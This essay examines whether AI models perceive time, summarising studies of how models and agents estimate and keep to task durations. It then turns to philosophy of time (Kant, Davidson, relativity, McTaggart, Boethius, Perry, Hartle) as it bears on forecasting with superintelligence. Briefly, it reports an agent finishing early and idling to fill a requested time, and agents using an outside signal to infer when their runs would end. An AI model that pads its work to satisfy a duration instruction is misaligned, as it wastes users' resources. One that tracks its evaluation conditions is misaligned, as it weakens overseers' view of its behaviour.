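A model may know that an empty evening seems to pass slowly and still not know how long its own answer took. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, looked for evidence that models act on the passage of time. In the first of three experiments, they showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. If the speed is constant, the longer reply takes more time, and the models got this right between 67% and 92% of the time. The researchers then added false time records in which the longer reply had finished sooner, so the correct answer became the shorter reply. The two smallest models chose it in 27% and 48% of cases, while two models trained to reason before answering chose it in 98% or more.

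In the second experiment, the models answered 2,017 questions, with and without a message from the user such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". The message shortened their answers by 5% to 11% on average, depending on the set of questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the third, a game, a model had to find a hidden bomb on a grid of 64 squares during a countdown. Every 500 tokens of reasoning took, for example, five seconds off the clock. Some models wrote less at each step as the time ran down, and one hardly changed.

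Wang and colleagues conclude that models have some awareness of passing time. They admit that the shorter answers may simply reflect how closely "quick" and "brief" are associated in the text that models learn from. The game doesn't rule this out, because it gave the models the number of seconds left at every step. It shows that some models can respond to a clock, but not that they have a sense of time.

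In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models without access to a clock how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then measured how long they took. The median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times for the older GPT-4o. Two small open models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration, and their estimates were not reliably related to the actual times. GPT-4o also misjudged tasks it had already finished, estimating 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8 seconds and, in longer jobs with tools, 30 seconds for work that had lasted ten minutes.

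He also asked which of two tasks would take longer. In eleven of the pairs, the task with the harder label was the quicker one. For example, a program for managing a computer's cache, labelled "hard", took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 got two of the eleven right, which suggests that it was judging by difficulty. The evidence is weak, because guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time, and if all four models in the test were guessing, there was roughly a one-in-eight chance that at least one would score that low. The other three got five or six right, as guessing would predict.

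Garikaparthi has a good explanation for why models are bad at this. They know from training how long tasks take people, and an operator can give them the date and time, but they have no access to their own speed or to the time that passes while they write. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a fast chip, 20 on a home computer and 8 over a network, and the model receives the same request text in each case.

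Newer systems do better. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks, from science questions to software projects that take hours. They asked each agent for a forecast, then had it do the task in a separate session with no time limit. In other runs, they told the agents how long to work, from about a minute to 60 hours.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median time taken | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time |
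|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 63% |

Individual forecasts were still poor, missing by a typical factor of between 2.6 and 3.8, but they rose roughly in proportion to the time the tasks took. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average for both quick and slow tasks, so a user could improve them a good deal by dividing by three. Two agents from earlier in the project had predicted about an hour and a half for almost every task. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which is known as the planning fallacy, but these agents mostly overestimated.

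The models can't just have been repeating how long the work would take a person, because in a preliminary study Sol and an earlier version of Fable gave estimates three or four times longer for a skilled human than for themselves. For rebuilding one large program, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person.

Forecasting how long a task will take and keeping to a set time were separate skills. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but when told how long to work, it was off by a factor of only 1.18. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. Given sixteen times as long for the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12 times as long. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify from timed records, Astra seemed to finish the work and then pause itself until the time was up.

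### What a clock supplies

If models lack information about time, a clock should help. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by asking each agent how long a finished piece of work had taken. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. They were nearly as good without it, as long as the agent could see the record of its session, which contained clues such as file dates and the number of seconds each command had taken. When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose from 7% to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents' typical errors rose to a factor of about 2.6. The agents had been inferring the time from the clues and had little other information about it.

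But agents don't always check a clock when they have one. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before checking the time. It said it wanted to keep to the 75 seconds, then took about five more minutes to answer. It had started counting only when it first checked the clock, so it left out the first ten minutes.

An earlier, larger study, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025), found the same weakness. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user asks, after a short or long gap, about something the assistant has already looked up. The assistant can repeat what it found or look again. A share price needs checking again after a few minutes, but the Earth's radius doesn't, even after a year. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed.

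The researchers scored 18 models on a scale where guessing would earn 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without message timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often in general, including when there was no need. Stating the length of the gap outright made little difference. In one family of models, fewer than 4% of the written reasoning samples quoted any of the timestamps. The models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, as if they were judging elapsed time by the number of messages.

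A general reminder that time was passing had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few of the stronger models. Further training greatly improved every model on which Cheng and colleagues tried it, even in kinds of situation that were not in the training examples. So models can learn to use the time, but they may need training to do it. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and the ones given further training were small, so newer agents may need less training.

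Garikaparthi concludes that timestamps from outside won't be enough and that the problem needs a deeper solution. The later results suggest this is too pessimistic about estimating elapsed time, which is easy with a clock. It may still be right about forecasts, because a clock can't measure how long an agent will take to do something it hasn't started.

None of these failures looks like an alien concept of time. When Sol forecasts 15 minutes for a job that takes 6, it makes a mistake in ordinary units, and we can measure it. The newer agents give longer forecasts for tasks that turn out to take longer, nearly in proportion, and correct their estimates when they see a clock. This is evidence that they mean something by the word "minutes", since it is most of what we would look for in a person who understood the word.

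### Minds that learn from something else

The human-like results probably won't carry over to every possible superintelligence. If developers trained one mainly on sensor recordings, simulated worlds or the output of other AI systems, there would be no reason to expect it to bunch distant centuries together, or to think that Emily's evening with the fan dragged. Today's models seem to have picked up these habits largely from human writing, and nothing suggests that intelligence requires them.

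A sense of external time is more likely to develop, however a system learns, because agents without one do worse. A trading system that bids after the market closes earns nothing, whatever its training data. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents may learn to control their running time through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) if the training emphasizes instructions about duration, but they didn't test this. They also cite a public investigation of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used a regular external signal to work out when their runs would end. If that account is right, the agents had a use for knowing the time and found a way to track it without a clock.

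Honeybees can learn the time of day without any text to learn from. In 1929 the biologist Ingeborg Beling reported that honeybees she had fed at the same hour each day returned at that hour even when the dish was empty. A beekeeper can predict when they will arrive without knowing how the wait feels to a bee, or whether it feels like anything. A superintelligence that had to deal with markets, power stations and people would have at least as much reason to follow their schedules as bees have to follow a feeding schedule. But punctuality doesn't show how a bee understands time, and a superintelligence could also keep perfect time while understanding it in a way no human has thought of.

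## Whether another mind could have a concept of time we cannot grasp

People may be able to learn a concept that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody had thought of curved spacetime in 1850, and physics students now learn about it in a term. If a superintelligence replaced our concept of time with a better one and could teach it to us, forecasters could learn it and write their forecasts in the new terms. The argument that forecasts would lose their meaning works only if the new concept is one that people could never learn, even with unlimited study and patient teaching.

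### Reasons to think there could be one

Immanuel Kant gave the classic reason to think another mind might not share our concept of time. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that time is the form in which human minds receive everything they perceive, including their own thoughts, much as a photograph shows everything as flat. He thought we cannot tell whether other thinking beings perceive things under the same conditions. He wrote that a being that could perceive us without this form might know what we experience as changes, but its knowledge would include neither time nor change.

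Kant's view makes it easier to believe that another mind could have a concept of time we cannot grasp, but it doesn't support the conclusion that human forecasts would lose their meaning. He also held that time applies to everything people can ever perceive, which includes a meter reading in 2040. Even if a superintelligence knew a power station in a way that didn't involve time, we could still check a forecast against dated readings from the station's meter.

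There could also be facts that no human concept fits. Nagel (1974) pointed out in *What is it like to be a bat?* that infinities of different sizes would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. He thought some facts might stay out of our reach even if our species lasted forever, because our minds can't work with the concepts they require. His best-known example is what sonar is like for a bat. We can study the bat's brain and record its shrieks without learning that.

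But Nagel also wrote that a Martian without sight could understand lightning. It would never know how a flash looks to us, but it could learn about the electrical discharge, which doesn't depend on anyone's way of seeing it. A superintelligence's concept of time might depend on how things seem to it, like a bat's experience of sonar. We might then never share the concept, but we could still study what the superintelligence did, as the Martian studies lightning. If the concept instead describes how the world is arranged, the bat example gives us no reason to think we couldn't learn it.

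In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Dogs, for example, are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, and that we can never understand the causal connection between the two. Even if he is right, an anaesthetist can predict that a patient will be unconscious within a minute or so of an injection, and the patient can sensibly plan an operation around that prediction.

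McGinn may also have set the limit too low. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) replies that people may be able to state a true theory even if they can never grasp it intuitively. Quantum mechanics seems to be an example. Physicists use it every day to calculate what electrons will do, but few claim they can picture it.

Vinge thought the gap between us and superhuman minds would be far wider than the gap between any two human periods. In a passage More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge compared two visitors to 1997. Mark Twain would understand how the world worked after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish would remain "permanently clueless", as he thought we would be after the singularity. In an interview More also quotes, Vinge was less sure. He allowed that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no bigger than ours, with the rest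 operating outside its awareness, as much of our own thinking does.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of relying on wiser minds. He imagines ten million of them, each filling a fifty-floor building with computers, who spend a thousand years trying to understand everything. If we rely on them with what he calls concrete deference, we expect them to answer our questions, such as which drugs work against which cancers. With sublime deference, we expect them to think about things we can't conceive of and to drop many of our questions. People in 1500 might have expected us to know the best methods of exorcism, and Aristotle might have expected a finished theory of the "vegetative soul", which he thought made plants grow, but people stopped asking those questions without ever answering them.

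Carlsmith thinks we should expect some of both, with more dropped questions in subjects where we are already confused. One such subject is whether time really passes. Philosophers have argued about it for more than two thousand years, and a superintelligence might well drop the question. But nobody is confused in the same way about whether the 8:15 train left before the 8:40. Some concepts also survive a complete change in how we explain them. Carlsmith notes that we now think of rocks as collections of particles but still call them rocks.

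*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a similar distinction. It predicts that advanced AI systems will replace our theoretical concepts, much as modern physicists have replaced those of the ancient Greeks, but will probably keep something close to our concepts of dogs, tables and people. There may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features we already use. Some concepts involving time are theoretical, such as "spacetime", and others are ordinary, such as "before lunch".

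The goldfish comparison also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, with people above goldfish and superintelligences above people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this assumption. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and argue that there are so many kinds of goal and environment that any single score would be arbitrary. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others.

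This removes one reason to expect that we would understand nothing about a superintelligence, but it makes it more likely that we would fail to understand some things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a case that has already occurred. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will mistake one object for another. Experiments published in 2019 showed that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, rather than simply failing to understand the pictures. These programs already sort images partly by features for which we have no concepts. Researchers were still able to discover this by experiment, and they can reliably produce the mistakes.

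### Whether an untranslatable concept makes sense

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf believed that Hopi, a language spoken in Arizona, expressed a worldview so foreign that nobody could "calibrate" it with English. Time was his main example. He wrote that Hopi had no words or grammatical forms that referred directly to what we call time. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, pointed out that Whorf had used English to explain what his Hopi sentences meant, which should have been impossible if he was right. Whorf was also wrong about Hopi. In *Hopi Time* (1983), the linguist Ekkehart Malotki documented the language's many ways of talking about time in more than 600 pages.

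Davidson asked whether there could be a language that we couldn't translate at all. One suggestion is that it would count as a language, and not just noise, because it organises its speakers' experience. But you can only organise something that has parts. You can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but you would be baffled if somebody told you to organise the closet itself and leave those alone. If the alien language organises events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, it already divides up the world much as ours does.

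Another suggestion is that the language fits the facts, which Davidson thought meant only that its sentences are mostly true. An alien way of thinking would then be mostly true but impossible to translate. He denied that we understand this combination, because our idea of truth depends on translation. We can say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, but only because we can translate it into English. We couldn't complete such a statement for a sentence we can't translate.

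Davidson thought that partial failures of translation make sense only against a background of agreement. If your friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, he may have mistaken the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You can wonder which it is because you agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat. Similarly, if a superintelligence told us that a contract had expired before anyone signed it, we would suspect that it meant something unusual by "before", but only if we understood what it meant by "contract" and "signed".

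Many philosophers think Davidson's argument is too quick. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can't understand general relativity, and if one of them discovered Davidson's argument, he would conclude that there was nothing beyond his grasp to understand. He would be wrong, and it is hard to see why the argument should be more reliable when we use it.

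A superintelligence would also differ from the speakers Davidson had in mind because it could probably speak our language. He said he would ignore cases where translation works in only one direction, but we should expect such a case with a superintelligence. A system that had learned from human text could discuss our concept of time in English and then tell us it had a better one that English couldn't express. If it used this concept to make predictions we could check but couldn't have made ourselves, that would be fairly good evidence for a concept we couldn't translate.

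Davidson considered a chain of translators in which somebody can translate Plutonian into Saturnian and Saturnian into English, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we could know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian at all. If each AI system in a series explained its successor to its predecessor, people could check the first few explanations but probably not the last.

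His argument still limits how much a superintelligence's thinking could differ from ours before we had no reason to call it thinking about time. A system that traded electricity and signed contracts would have to use dates that its customers could follow. If nothing it said or did corresponded to "before", "after" or "Tuesday", we would have no grounds for saying it had a strange concept of time rather than a concept of something else or no concept at all.

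### Whether people can learn anything that can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Davidson. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people can explain anything that can be explained. A superintelligence might have more speed and memory, but on his view it couldn't find an explanation that we couldn't in principle understand. We could use computers to make up for any lack of speed or memory, as people have long used pencil and paper.

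The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in a 1998 debate about Vinge's ideas. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything. Our theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and far more limited ones. People are already general systems. Hanson accepted that we might need new concepts to understand new kinds of mind, but saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

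Damien Sullivan, who took part in the same debate, compared minds to computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can do far more than one with 4 kilobytes, but both are computers, and a wristwatch isn't. He thought a superintelligence would differ from us as the larger computer differs from the smaller one. He called it "purely a matter of belief" to expect another difference like the one between a watch and a computer, though he admitted that if he was wrong, he might never know.

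These arguments rest on Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that one fairly simple machine, with the right instructions and enough memory, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. A person with a rule book, a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same. So if a superintelligence's thinking is a computation, such a person could in principle work through all of it.

But the clerk might not understand any of it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols, without knowing a word of the language. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything either, but you can disagree with him about that and still accept that the man doesn't know what he is saying. So someone can carry out every step of a thought without being able to think it.

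Unlimited paper and time are also large assumptions. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years, and some explanations may be longer than that. In 2016 three computer scientists used a supercomputer to prove that if you color every whole number from 1 to 7,825 either red or blue, some three numbers for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*² must all be the same color. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, and reading that much English text would take about 15,000 people fifty years each. If each person read one part, none of them would have followed the whole, although Hanson observed that groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

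So the claim that we can understand anything seems doubtful for people with limited lifespans. But the same proof is encouraging for forecasters. Anyone who remembers some school mathematics can understand what it proves and confidently predict that the next person who tries to color the numbers will fail. If a superintelligence had a theory of time that took 15,000 lifetimes to follow, we might still understand and use many of its results.

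Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, takes a position between the two sides. He notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while today's artificial neural networks can contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of them unnamed. People can keep only about five to seven items in mind at once, and they work around this limit by combining many things into one abstract idea and then building on it. Wolfram, who has been designing a computer language for nearly half a century, finds that people can usually move up only one level of abstraction at a time, but that the higher levels rarely feel different in kind once people reach them. He expects bigger brains would reach higher levels.

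He supposes that such a mind could give us a rough version of its thoughts, as an adult does for a five-year-old. But he also compares us to a dog that listens to people discussing philosophy and catches only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". A five-year-old would learn much more than the dog, but even the dog would learn something useful for forecasting, because if it catches the word "walk", it knows roughly what will happen next.

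Wolfram also describes a mind whose own time would have a different shape. People have a single thread of experience, but this mind would have threads that split and merge, so it would think in "a graph of thoughts" rather than a stream. He thinks such a mind would need a different design, not just more neurons. We can hardly imagine what such a life would be like, but programmers work with histories of this shape every day in version control software, which records changes that several people make separately and later combine. Each version comes after the versions it builds on, but two versions on separate branches need not have any order.

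### What relativity changed

Physical time turned out to have a similar structure. Until 1905, nearly everyone assumed that the whole universe shared a single present moment. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity overturned that assumption.

Suppose that two people walk past each other at a relative speed *v* of 1.5 metres a second, along a line that points towards a galaxy at a distance *L*. As they pass, each works out what is happening in the galaxy "now". If *c* is the speed of light, their answers differ by

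*vL*/*c*².

The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and the walkers' relative speed is about one 200-millionth of the speed of light. The times in Andromeda that they count as "now" therefore differ by 2.5 million years divided by 200 million, which is 0.0125 years, or about 4.6 days. A star there may have exploded yesterday according to the person walking towards it and still have more than three days left according to the other, and both are right.

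They do agree about the order of any two events that could have influenced each other. Suppose that one observer measures a time Δ*t* and a distance Δ*x* between two events. For another observer, who moves at speed *v* along the same line, the time between them is

Δ*t*′ = *γ*(Δ*t* − *v*Δ*x*/*c*²),

where *γ* is a positive number that depends only on the speed. If the earlier event could have influenced the later one, a signal no faster than light could have travelled between them, so Δ*x* is at most *c*Δ*t*. That makes *v*Δ*x*/*c*² at most (*v*/*c*)Δ*t*, which is less than Δ*t* because *v* is less than *c*. So Δ*t*′ is positive too, and both observers put the same event first. The walkers disagree about the exploding star only because nothing that happens there this week can affect them, or be affected by them, for about 2.5 million years.

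Some philosophers take this as evidence for eternalism. For forecasters, it matters more that little had to change. Between opposite sides of the Earth, the walkers' disagreement is about a fifth of a nanosecond, so relativity made no difference to calendars or railway timetables and almost none to long-range forecasts. In 1887 the astronomer Theodor von Oppolzer published a list of 8,000 solar eclipses up to the year 2161, calculated from Newton's physics, which assumes a single universal time. Einstein showed in 1905 that this assumption was wrong, but the Moon's shadow still crossed Iceland and Spain on 12 August 2026, one of the dates on Oppolzer's list.

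A physicist in 1900 would have found the forecast "A star in Andromeda will explode on 1 March 2040" perfectly clear. We now know from relativity that it may be true for one of two people walking past each other and false for the other, so it has no definite answer until the forecaster says whose time it uses. A better concept of time took away part of the forecast's meaning, and this is probably the best historical evidence for the argument that a superintelligence's concept of time could do the same to our forecasts. But the forecaster can easily fix the problem by predicting that light from the explosion will reach Earth on 1 March 2040.

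Relativity also suggests that Kant's limit, if there is one, is less strict than it sounds. Hardly anyone can picture a universe without a single present, yet physicists learned to do calculations about such a universe. A defender of Kant could reply that he was writing about experience, and that each person still experiences events in one order. That may be true, but people still learned the better theory.

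A fast mind might find relativity more natural than we do. Wolfram points out that light from everything around us arrives within the milliseconds our brains take to register it, so we seem to see our surroundings all at once. For a mind that ran a million times faster, light would cover only 300 metres per second of processing time, so it would see the far end of a street noticeably late. Such a mind might never form the idea that everyone shares one present. Humans could still grasp its concept of time, which nobody had before 1905 but which people can now learn from a textbook.

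### What a better theory would have to keep

At everyday speeds and distances, *γ* is almost exactly 1, *vL*/*c*² is too small to notice, and relativity gives almost the same answers as Newton. A later theory of time, whoever invented it, would also have to give nearly the same answers under these conditions. Oppolzer's eclipses happened when he said they would, so a theory that gave other dates would be worse. To predict anything about power stations, a superintelligence would need a theory that fits the dated readings people already have.

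A superintelligence would not have to keep our concepts. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that words such as "mass" change their meaning when one theory replaces another, and the meaning of "time" may have changed in 1905, when Einstein published special relativity. But the philosopher Donald Davidson remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at describing the old ideas in modern language. People can use a new theory to explain why an old forecast came true, even if they would now word the forecast differently.

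Some theories in physics leave time out. The Wheeler–DeWitt equation, published in 1967, was an early attempt to describe the whole universe with quantum theory, and it has no time variable. Researchers who take the equation seriously try to explain how the time that clocks measure could arise from something else, rather than concluding that clocks are an illusion. Temperature is a helpful comparison because no single atom has one, yet weather forecasts kept their meaning after physicists discovered this.

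Some concepts are abandoned because they turn out to refer to nothing. If somebody in 1500 predicted that a certain exorcist would drive out forty demons in the coming year, the prediction could not have been right, because there were no demons. Dates would fail in the same way only if clocks didn't measure anything. But clocks based on pendulums, quartz crystals and atoms agree very closely, and any future theory would have to account for that.

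A superintelligence could undermine our forecasts more if it found a way to send signals faster than light. The proof that everyone agrees on the order of connected events would then fail, and observers could disagree about whether a cause came before its effect. Nobody has found any sign that such signals are possible. A less exotic exception is a superintelligence that spreads across many star systems. A forecast such as "It will reach a thousand stars by 2400" would need the same correction as the forecast about Andromeda.

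On Earth, the forecasts most at risk are probably those about the superintelligence's mind. The forecast "In 2040 it will still intend to keep the treaty" assumes that it has intentions and that they last from year to year. If its threads of thought split and merge, or if "intention" describes it no better than "vegetative soul" describes a plant, that forecast might be neither true nor false. A government could get an answer it can check by asking instead whether a chip factory closed under the treaty will be drawing power on 1 January 2040.

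## Past, future and the direction of causes

For us, 1 January 2040 is in the future, but perhaps it wouldn't be for a mind that saw all of time at once. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could do all the calculations. Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, quote his conclusion that "the future just like the past would be present before its eyes". Such a mind would not need to make forecasts, but our forecasts would still have meaning. If we made one about a chip factory in 2040, the mind could see the factory and tell us whether we were right.

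### Whether there is a future to see

Philosophers disagree about whether the future exists. Presentists think that only the present does. In their view, dinosaurs existed and the people of 2140 will exist, but neither group is part of reality. Eternalists think that the past, present and future are equally real, and that 2140 is elsewhere in time just as Australia is elsewhere in space for somebody in Geneva.

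The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart gave this dispute its usual terms in 1908, when he pointed out that we order events in two ways. His A series runs from the past through the present to the future, and events move along it, so the opening of a power station is first future, then present, then past. His B series uses only "earlier" and "later", and these relations never change. For example, 1912 is always earlier than 2026. Tensed statements place an event in the A series, and tenseless statements place it in the B series.

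McTaggart argued that time needs real change, which only the A series (events ordered as past, present and future) provides. He also argued that the A series contradicts itself, because every event would have to be past, present and future. One reply is that an event has these properties one after another, since it was future, is present and will be past. McTaggart answered that "was" and "will be" already assume the A series, and he concluded that time is unreal. Few philosophers accept that conclusion, but they still disagree about whether the present really moves or the B series (events ordered as earlier and later) is enough. On the second view, a kettle changes if it is cold at 8:00 and hot at 8:05.

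A superintelligence could see 2040 directly only if 2040 were real, which presentists deny. Even if it is real, that doesn't make it visible, just as nobody on Earth can yet see the real events happening this week in the Andromeda galaxy.

If eternalism is right, the events of 2040 are as real as today's, and a forecast about them is already true or false. This is harder to maintain under presentism. Aristotle asked whether it can be true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and some philosophers think such a statement is neither true nor false until the day comes. That would apply to all forecasts about undecided matters, including those people made long before computers, and they would still turn out true or false when the day came.

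### A God who knows all times at once

The best-developed account of a mind that sees all of time comes from theology. The Roman philosopher Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in about 524, while in prison awaiting execution. In it he asks how anybody can act freely if God already knows what they will do. He answers that God doesn't know anything beforehand, because all times are present to God. He defines eternity as "the complete possession all at once of illimitable life" (translated by Stump and Kretzmann in *Eternity*, 1981). By this definition, an eternal being has its whole life at once, while we have lost yesterday and don't yet have tomorrow.

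The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eternity in Christian Thought* describes two of his comparisons. The centre of a circle has the same relation to every point on the circumference, and someone on a hilltop can see at a glance everything that happens on the road below. Watching people on the road doesn't make them walk, and Boethius thought God's knowledge doesn't force anyone to act either.

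Stump and Kretzmann argue that this idea is coherent. On their reading, an eternal being is alive, unlike a number, and its life can't begin or end. Its life has duration, but no part of it comes before any other. Its present is therefore infinitely long, without a past or a future.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny objected that if his typing and the great fire of Rome are both simultaneous with the whole of eternity, then Nero is fiddling while Kenny types. Stump and Kretzmann answered by defining a kind of simultaneity that can hold only between something eternal and something in time. The fire and the typing are each simultaneous with eternity in this sense, but they can't be simultaneous with each other in this sense because both are in time.

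Critics have asked how something can have duration if no part of it is earlier than another, and how an eternal being could observe an event as happening now unless the observation began at that moment. In *Eternal present and Stump-Kretzmann eternity* (1999), William Lane Craig argued that the "eternal present" makes sense only as a sort of second time in which ours is embedded.

Even if the idea is coherent, it doesn't fit a superintelligence. A computer's operations happen one after another, so its life would have earlier and later parts however much it knew. Boethius's God also wouldn't make human forecasts meaningless. Just as the watcher on the hill can see who is ahead of whom on the road, God knows that Rome burned before Kenny typed. If God also knows how much electricity data centres use in 2040, there is a correct figure for forecasters to estimate.

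### Knowing that it is noon now

A mind that knew everything in this way might still lack something that ordinary people know. In 1959 the philosopher Arthur Prior considered what we mean when we say "Thank goodness that's over", for instance after a visit to the dentist. We can't just be glad that the visit ends at four o'clock on a certain Friday, because we may have known that for weeks without feeling any relief. Prior thought we are glad about something that a statement of the date alone leaves out.

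John Perry made a similar point about action. In his example, a professor believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, and stays at his desk. At noon he realises that it starts *now*, and gets up. "Noon" and "now" refer to the same time, so he seems to believe the same thing about the meeting as before, yet only the new belief explains why he leaves. It is a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when one is.

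Suppose a superintelligence had a complete list of events with their dates, including the opening of a sluice gate at noon on 3 May 2031. If it had to open the gate itself, it would also need to know when noon had come, which it couldn't learn from the list. The philosopher David Lewis described a similar case, in which two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows whether he is the one on the tallest mountain throwing down manna or the one on the coldest mountain throwing thunderbolts.

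D. H. Mellor, who defended the tenseless view, agreed that we need beliefs with "now" in them but thought ordinary dated facts make them true. If the professor thinks "The meeting starts now" at noon, he is right because the meeting starts at noon. If Mellor is right, a timeless knower would know all the facts and lack only a way of thinking about them that is useful to creatures in time.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), which is discussed in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*. They denied that words like "now" and "I" have a special role in explaining action, since replacing other kinds of words with different words for the same thing can also spoil an explanation. For example, Lois Lane will cross a room to meet Superman, but not to meet Clark Kent. In *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, Perry (2020) replied that many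 critics had confused whether such a replacement can make a report of someone's beliefs false with what difference a belief makes to the person who has it.

Perry seems to be right on the narrow question of acting at the right time. A complete list of facts would include the one more fact Lois needs, that Clark Kent is Superman, but no further dated fact would help the professor.

But someone can arrange for an act to happen at the right time without knowing when that time has come. Thomas Aquinas compared God to a doctor who prescribes both a medicine and the hour for taking it. The doctor can then forget about it, but the patient has to watch the clock. A superintelligence could likewise send out dated instructions and have simple timers trigger them. Something in the system must still respond when noon arrives. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the professor's position when it overran its 75 seconds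 on the chemistry question.

Another reason a mind inside the universe couldn't see the future as Boethius's God does is that its predictions can affect what it is predicting. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, gives the example of asking a computer whether the answer it is about to give is "no". If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa. Election forecasts that change how people vote cause a milder version of the problem. Ismael thinks the future stays open for us because our beliefs about it can help determine it.

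### A robot with a different present

In *The Physics of 'Now'*, the physicist James Hartle (2005) asked how a machine would come to have a past and a present. He imagined a robot that takes pictures of its surroundings at regular intervals. It puts the newest in a memory slot called *P*₀, moves each older picture along by one slot, and erases the oldest. When it decides what to do, it looks directly only at the picture in *P*₀. The older pictures affect its choices through a simplified model of the world, which Hartle calls a schema. The robot updates this model in the background.

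The picture in *P*₀ is the robot's present, and the others are its remembered past. Hartle suggests that for people, each picture would last about a tenth of a second. Time seems to flow because information keeps entering and leaving *P*₀. On this account, past and present are features of how the robot handles its records, not of the universe, which has no single "now".

A designer could therefore wire the robot differently, and Hartle considered three such designs. The "split screen" robot looks directly at the newest picture and one older one, so its present consists of two separate times. The "always behind" robot looks only at an older picture. It has already stored more recent ones, so it could be said to remember a little of its own future, but its answers about what was happening would be out of date. The "no schema" robot uses all its pictures equally and would recall everything as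 vividly as the present.

Hartle thinks all three would do worse than the original. To catch a fly, a frog needs to know where the fly is now, not where it was ten seconds ago, so an always-behind frog would go hungry. A split-screen frog would waste attention on old information, and a robot without a schema would waste computing power. Hartle conjectures that any small creature or machine that has to act in a world like ours will have a past, present and future like ours.

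*Small* is an important condition. Hartle imagines a newsreader on the capital planet of a galactic empire who wants to broadcast "The Galaxy Today", but the latest news from the edge of the galaxy is 60,000 years old. A very fast superintelligence would have a similar problem on Earth, because light would be slow relative to its thinking.

The conjecture is also weaker for a mind with plenty of computing power, because the main objection to the no-schema design is that it is wasteful. Language models already resemble that design in that they process the whole conversation at every step, although training also gives them something like a schema. But all of Hartle's robots keep their pictures in order. An always-behind robot would learn the same 2040 electricity figures a little late.

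### Whether causes have a direction

A superintelligence might also do without our idea of causes. In 1913 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that physicists already did, and called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". Newton's equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time. From the positions and speeds of the Sun, Earth and Moon today, an astronomer can calculate both past and future eclipses. Nothing in the equations makes the Moon's position in March the cause of its position in April rather than the reverse.

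People who have to make decisions can't easily give up the idea of causes. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright described a letter in which a company that sold life insurance to teachers said its customers lived longer than other companies' customers. That may have been true, but buying a policy doesn't make anyone live longer. To plan sensibly, we have to distinguish correlations we can use from those we can't. Price and Weslake add that physicists use ordinary one-way causal reasoning as much as anyone else.

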